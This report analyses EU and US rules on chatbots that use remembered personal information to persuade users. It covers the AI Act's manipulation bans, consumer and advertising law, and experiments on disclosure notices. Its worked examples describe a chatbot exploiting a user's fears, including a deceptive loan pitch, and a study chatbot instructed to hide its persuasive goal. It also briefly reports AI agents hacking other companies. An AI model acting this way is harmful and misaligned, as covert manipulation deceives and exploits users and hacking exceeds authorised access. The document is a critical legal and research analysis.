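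The Act doesn't define manipulative techniques, but the guidelines describe them as techniques that undermine a person's free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or the person's situation. One of the Commission's examples is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data and influences that person to the point of significant harm.

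To establish distortion, an authority only has to show that the technique was likely to change people's behaviour, not that it did. It normally considers the average member of the group that the system targets. But a tailored message may work on one person and have no effect on the average person, so the guidelines let authorities consider a particular individual instead.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on its severity, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how vulnerable the person is and how many people it affects. But under the guidelines, the effect on individuals must be significant in each case. On this reading, a pitch that costs a million people €5 each probably harms nobody significantly, even though it takes €5 million in total. This definition of significant harm therefore excludes much of what a company could gain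 from slightly more persuasive recommendations to a very large number of users.

The other ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behavior and significant harm, but it doesn't require that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. Debt and temporary unemployment can count as economic situations. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it could still fall under the ban on techniques.

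### A remembered worry under the two bans

Whether a chatbot may use what it remembers about the accountant depends heavily on what it is selling. Suppose it makes her one of three offers:

| Offer | Technique | Distorted decision | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet course with a refund, pitched to her fear of failure | Arguable, since the reasons are true but the tailoring is hidden | Hard to show | No |
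| A calming app, pitched to her panic attacks | Arguable, especially if the chatbot hides that the company earns a commission | Hard to show | Probably not |
| A €9,000 retraining loan, pitched after she loses her job, with a false claim that nobody hires accountants any more | Deceptive | Likely | Likely |

Only the loan looks like a clear case. It might also break the ban on exploiting vulnerable people, because she is unemployed. That ban wouldn't cover the spreadsheet course, because a fear of failure is not a disability or an economic situation. Her panic attacks might count as a disability if they were part of a long-term condition. The Commission's examples include a therapeutic chatbot that exploits people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products, but a cheap app would still be unlikely to cause significant harm.

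The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people accurate information to decide with. Under the guidelines, personalized advertising is not manipulative in itself, but it is if a system secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The spreadsheet pitch falls somewhere between these cases, because it gives the accountant accurate information but conceals why she is getting that information and not, say, a price comparison.

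Even the loan case could be hard to prove. An authority would need records showing that the model had the note about her when it wrote the pitch, and then evidence that the technique led to her decision. Suppose that 10 in every 100 people like her take the loan when the chatbot has no memory of them, and 12 do when it has. If the memory deterred nobody, it caused two of those 12 loans, so there is a one in six chance that it caused hers. The authority could rely on the group result, since the ban covers likely effects, but the company could reply that an increase of two percentage points is a minor influence, not an appreciable impairment.

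Slow influence is harder still. If the chatbot agrees for years that she should stay in accounting, it may not have distorted any single decision. She might be miserable, but the company could blame her employer, the economy or her own caution. The guidelines exclude harm from outside causes that the company couldn't reasonably foresee or control.

National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. So far, no authority appears to have punished a company under the Act for manipulative persuasion by a chatbot. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other companies, not because of manipulation.

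The AI Office may have a more practical way to address persuasion through the Act's requirement that developers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) quotes the Commission as including "harmful manipulation" among these risks. An assessment of a whole model can use randomized tests on thousands of people, without having to establish why a particular person took out a loan.

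### Consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive dates from 2005 but may fit the accountant's case better. As the European Commission notes, it does not require significant harm. The directive prohibits a misleading or aggressive practice if it is likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the decision.

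Sellers also have to make their commercial intent clear. If the chatbot recommends a calming app without revealing that the app's maker pays the company for each sale, the company has probably broken this rule, whether or not it used its knowledge of her panic attacks. Under the directive, knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement is also a sign of an aggressive practice. A chatbot's memory could contain a written record of what the trader knew about the customer, which can be hard to prove when the seller is a person in a shop.

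The directive applies only to commercial practices, so it doesn't cover political persuasion, or career advice in which nobody has a commercial interest. A company could also comply by labelling its recommendation of the app as paid, and still choose that app because of her panic attacks.

### Advertisements based on sensitive data

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, has a rule that would prevent this choice if it applied. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the rule, which bars "providers of online platforms" from showing people ads based on profiling that uses special-category data. According to Pinsent Masons' *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising*, the European Data Protection Board considers such ads illegal even if the user explicitly consents, which makes the DSA stricter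 than the GDPR on this point. A similar rule, reproduced by EdLaw, bars platforms from showing ads based on profiling to people they are reasonably certain are minors.

But these rules probably don't apply to a private conversation with a chatbot. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, as Facebook does with posts. The accountant's messages to ChatGPT go to the company and aren't spread to the public. The DSA's ban on deceptive interface design also covers only online platforms.

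On 31 August 2026, the European Commission put ChatGPT in a different category, as a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and hasn't designated the chat function separately. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function's risks because that function is a system related to the search engine.

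The extra duties start in January 2027. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to users' well-being, fundamental rights and elections, and the assessment must cover its advertising system. It will also have to publish a database of its ads and give approved researchers access to data. Researchers might then be able to test whether people with certain memories receive different ads. But none of these duties directly bans an ad based on the accountant's panic attacks.

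For now, OpenAI's policy of keeping ads away from sensitive conversations is stricter than the DSA's rules for search engines. During its test, the company also showed no ads to users it predicted were under 18. However, OpenAI could change its policies more easily than legislators could change a law. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced on 18 August that ads would reach 31 European countries the following week. Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) describes a January 2026 letter in which the US senator Ed Markey warned AI companies that ads in chatbots could exploit users' emotional connection to the chatbots. Labelling ads and separating them from answers doesn't fully address this concern, since an ad beside an answer can still benefit from the user's trust in the chatbot.

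### Political targeting

The EU has stricter rules for political ads. Under Regulation 2024/900, which has fully applied since October 2025, a political ad must have a label and name its sponsor. A campaign may use personal data to target online ads only if it collected the data from the people themselves and has their explicit consent. Even then, it can't use profiling based on special-category data, which includes political opinions. It must also tell people how it chose them and whether it used AI to do so.

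These rules would forbid a campaign from targeting an ad at someone because they had told a chatbot about their political doubts. The personalized model in the Polish election experiment had people's voting intentions, which a real campaign couldn't use for targeted advertising. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) state in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots. This may be too sweeping, because the regulation defines political advertising to include messages spread "by any means", which might cover a party's own chatbot. A general assistant that favours one side but has no connection to a campaign is much less likely to count as advertising.

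OpenAI avoids part of the problem by refusing political ads everywhere in ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads*. This ad policy doesn't stop a campaign from building its own persuasive chatbot on a model from OpenAI or another company.

### Companion chatbots in the United States

Some US states have passed laws on chatbots, and several of these laws rely on disclosure. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to sell something or influence a vote while deceiving people about its artificial identity. An operator can comply by clearly telling people that they are dealing with a bot.

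New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours after that, that the companion is not human. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law defines a companion as a system that retains information from earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. The law therefore treats memory as a way to keep users engaged, but it doesn't restrict what a chatbot may remember.

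California's SB 243 requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the companion chatbot for a human. Every three hours, the company must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Neither state's law specifically prohibits sales pitches that use a worry the user disclosed earlier, and a general assistant may not count as a companion.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has also required companies to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious.

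### Why a warning might work

The main theory behind warnings is the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. People learn over their lives what advertisers, salespeople and politicians want from them and which tactics they use. Recognizing a tactic changes how someone interprets the message. The accountant might see "full refund if it doesn't work out" as useful information until she realizes that the chatbot mentioned it because of her fear. She may then look for flaws in the offer or trust the chatbot less.

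She may also decide she wants the course anyway. The model predicts more resistance on average, but people can recognize a tactic and still think the product is good. The model also suggests that a notice will do little if it only tells people what they already know. For example, captioning a television commercial as a commercial probably wouldn't make anyone more suspicious.

### The experiment on disclosing intent

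Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this in late July 2026, the week before Article 50 took effect. They randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to three groups of about 500. Each participant discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, in a conversation of two to six rounds. The chatbot argued for the policy using facts and evidence, and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy.

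The chatbot worked the same way for everyone and had no information about each person's group. The groups differed only in the notices they saw. One group saw none. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat, and banners throughout the chat that identified the chatbot as an AI. The third group's card also warned that "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The card named the position the chatbot would argue for, explained how the chatbot would try to persuade them, quoted some of its instructions and revealed that the chatbot had to hide its goal. The third group's banners repeated the warning.

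People rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation:

| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| It is an AI | 13.1 |
| It is an AI, and it has instructions to change your opinion | 6.3 |

The AI label made practically no difference. After statistical adjustment, the gap between the first two groups was 0.06 points, and the experiment ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But at least 98% of people in every group realized they had talked to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the label. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label thought they had seen one.

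The warning about intent reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw the warning silently argued more with the chatbot, found it more manipulative and felt colder towards it, but were not clearly angrier. This fits the persuasion knowledge model fairly well. However, the researchers measured these reactions after people had given their new opinions, so the results can't establish that the reactions caused the smaller shift.

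The experiment is strong evidence that a very explicit warning can work, but the effect could be quite different in practice. The warning combined several pieces of information, and the statement that the chatbot had to hide its goal may have made people more suspicious than the goal itself. Some people may also have been reluctant to report a change of mind after reading that someone wanted to change it. The researchers chose issues on which chatbots had been especially persuasive before, and measured opinions only right after the chat.

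Real users might also start to ignore the warning over time. But participants had to chat for at least two rounds, whereas someone who saw this card on a campaign's website could leave, so the warning might protect some people more than the experiment suggests.

In the earlier experiments on conspiracy beliefs, by contrast, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made little difference to how much it did, although the comparison might not have detected even a halving of the effect. The chatbot argued against beliefs that people had just explained in detail, so its aim may have been obvious without a warning.

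Even with these uncertainties, the 6.8-point reduction is about 16 times the average gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found from giving models personal data. The two figures come from different experiments on different sets of issues, so the ratio is only a rough guide. It suggests that disclosing a political chatbot's purpose may be more useful than disclosing that it uses a profile.

The warning weakened an argument based on facts, and would presumably also weaken a truthful one from a health agency. People who read it also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign. Campaigns therefore have good reasons not to give such warnings voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audits, because otherwise a company could mislead people about its chatbot's purpose.

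### Why "Sponsored" labels did less

In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, more than half of the people who got a warning and "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book. The labels made no significant difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for their effect on that share, calculated from the reported margins of error, runs from a reduction of 12.5 points to an increase of 1.1. Persuasion had added 34 points, so the labels could have removed about a third of its effect, but probably not the half that the warning removed in the political experiment.

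One possible explanation is that the labels described the books more than the chatbot's behaviour. A person can read "Sponsored" and still take an enthusiastic description as honest advice. Without labels, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias, but four fifths of the products those people named as promoted were sponsored. The hard part seems to have been noticing the bias at all. Even with labels, many people failed to identify the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that they may not have connected a book's sponsorship with bias in the chatbot.

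People may also have recognized the promotion and not minded. A sponsored novel can be as good as any other, and they had little to lose by choosing one. Someone deciding on a policy has more reason to resist a campaign to change their mind. Researchers could test which explanation is right by repeating the book experiment with a notice that quotes the chatbot's instructions.

### Three things a notice can reveal

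A company could disclose three different facts to the accountant, and experiments have tested them to very different degrees:

| What the notice reveals | Example | Evidence with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | "You are chatting with an AI." | Tested directly, with practically no effect on persuasion |
| It intends to persuade | "This assistant has instructions to promote this course." | An explicit warning halved persuasion in politics, but a warning with labels had no clear effect on book choices |
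| It is using particular personal facts | "We chose this course because you said you were afraid of failing." | No clear test |

Current rules on chatbots mostly require the first notice, which seems to be the least effective. Consumer law and advertising rules require something closer to the second. Rules on targeted ads come closest to the third, because platforms and political advertisers must explain their main criteria for choosing who sees an ad. But an explanation such as "people interested in education" could satisfy such a rule without telling the accountant that the system had used her fear.

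Some experiments come close to testing the third notice. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found that warning people about microtargeting did not eliminate its persuasive advantage, but they studied ads, not conversations with a chatbot that remembered what people had told it. Participants in the study that gave a model people's heart rates learned about this halfway through, but there were only 24 of them. In the flood experiment, the assistant was less persuasive when it announced that it would adapt its explanations to people's jobs or hobbies and then did so. Because it never adapted them without announcing it, the effects of the announcement and the adaptation can't be separated.

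If the persuasion knowledge model is right, a notice naming the fact should help the accountant by showing her which tactic the chatbot was using. But she might also find the explanation considerate and trust the chatbot more, or the notice might remind her of her fear and make the refund more attractive.

Researchers could test whether naming the personal fact a chatbot used protects people from tailoring in particular. They would give the chatbot either real personal information about each participant or none, and randomly vary whether participants see a notice. When the chatbot has personal information, the notice could name the fact it used or say only that the chatbot is meant to sell something. If naming the fact protects against tailoring, it should reduce the extra persuasion that comes from personal information, not just the chatbot's overall persuasive effect. Because that extra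 effect is small, the experiment would need many thousands of participants.

A notice about personal facts would also have to be accurate. One based on ChatGPT's incomplete list of sources, for example, could omit the fact that shaped the offer. A notice about intent is easier to get right when a company has given the chatbot written instructions to promote something. If the chatbot gradually starts to favour better-paid jobs because of a user's old remark about money, there may be no such instruction to disclose.
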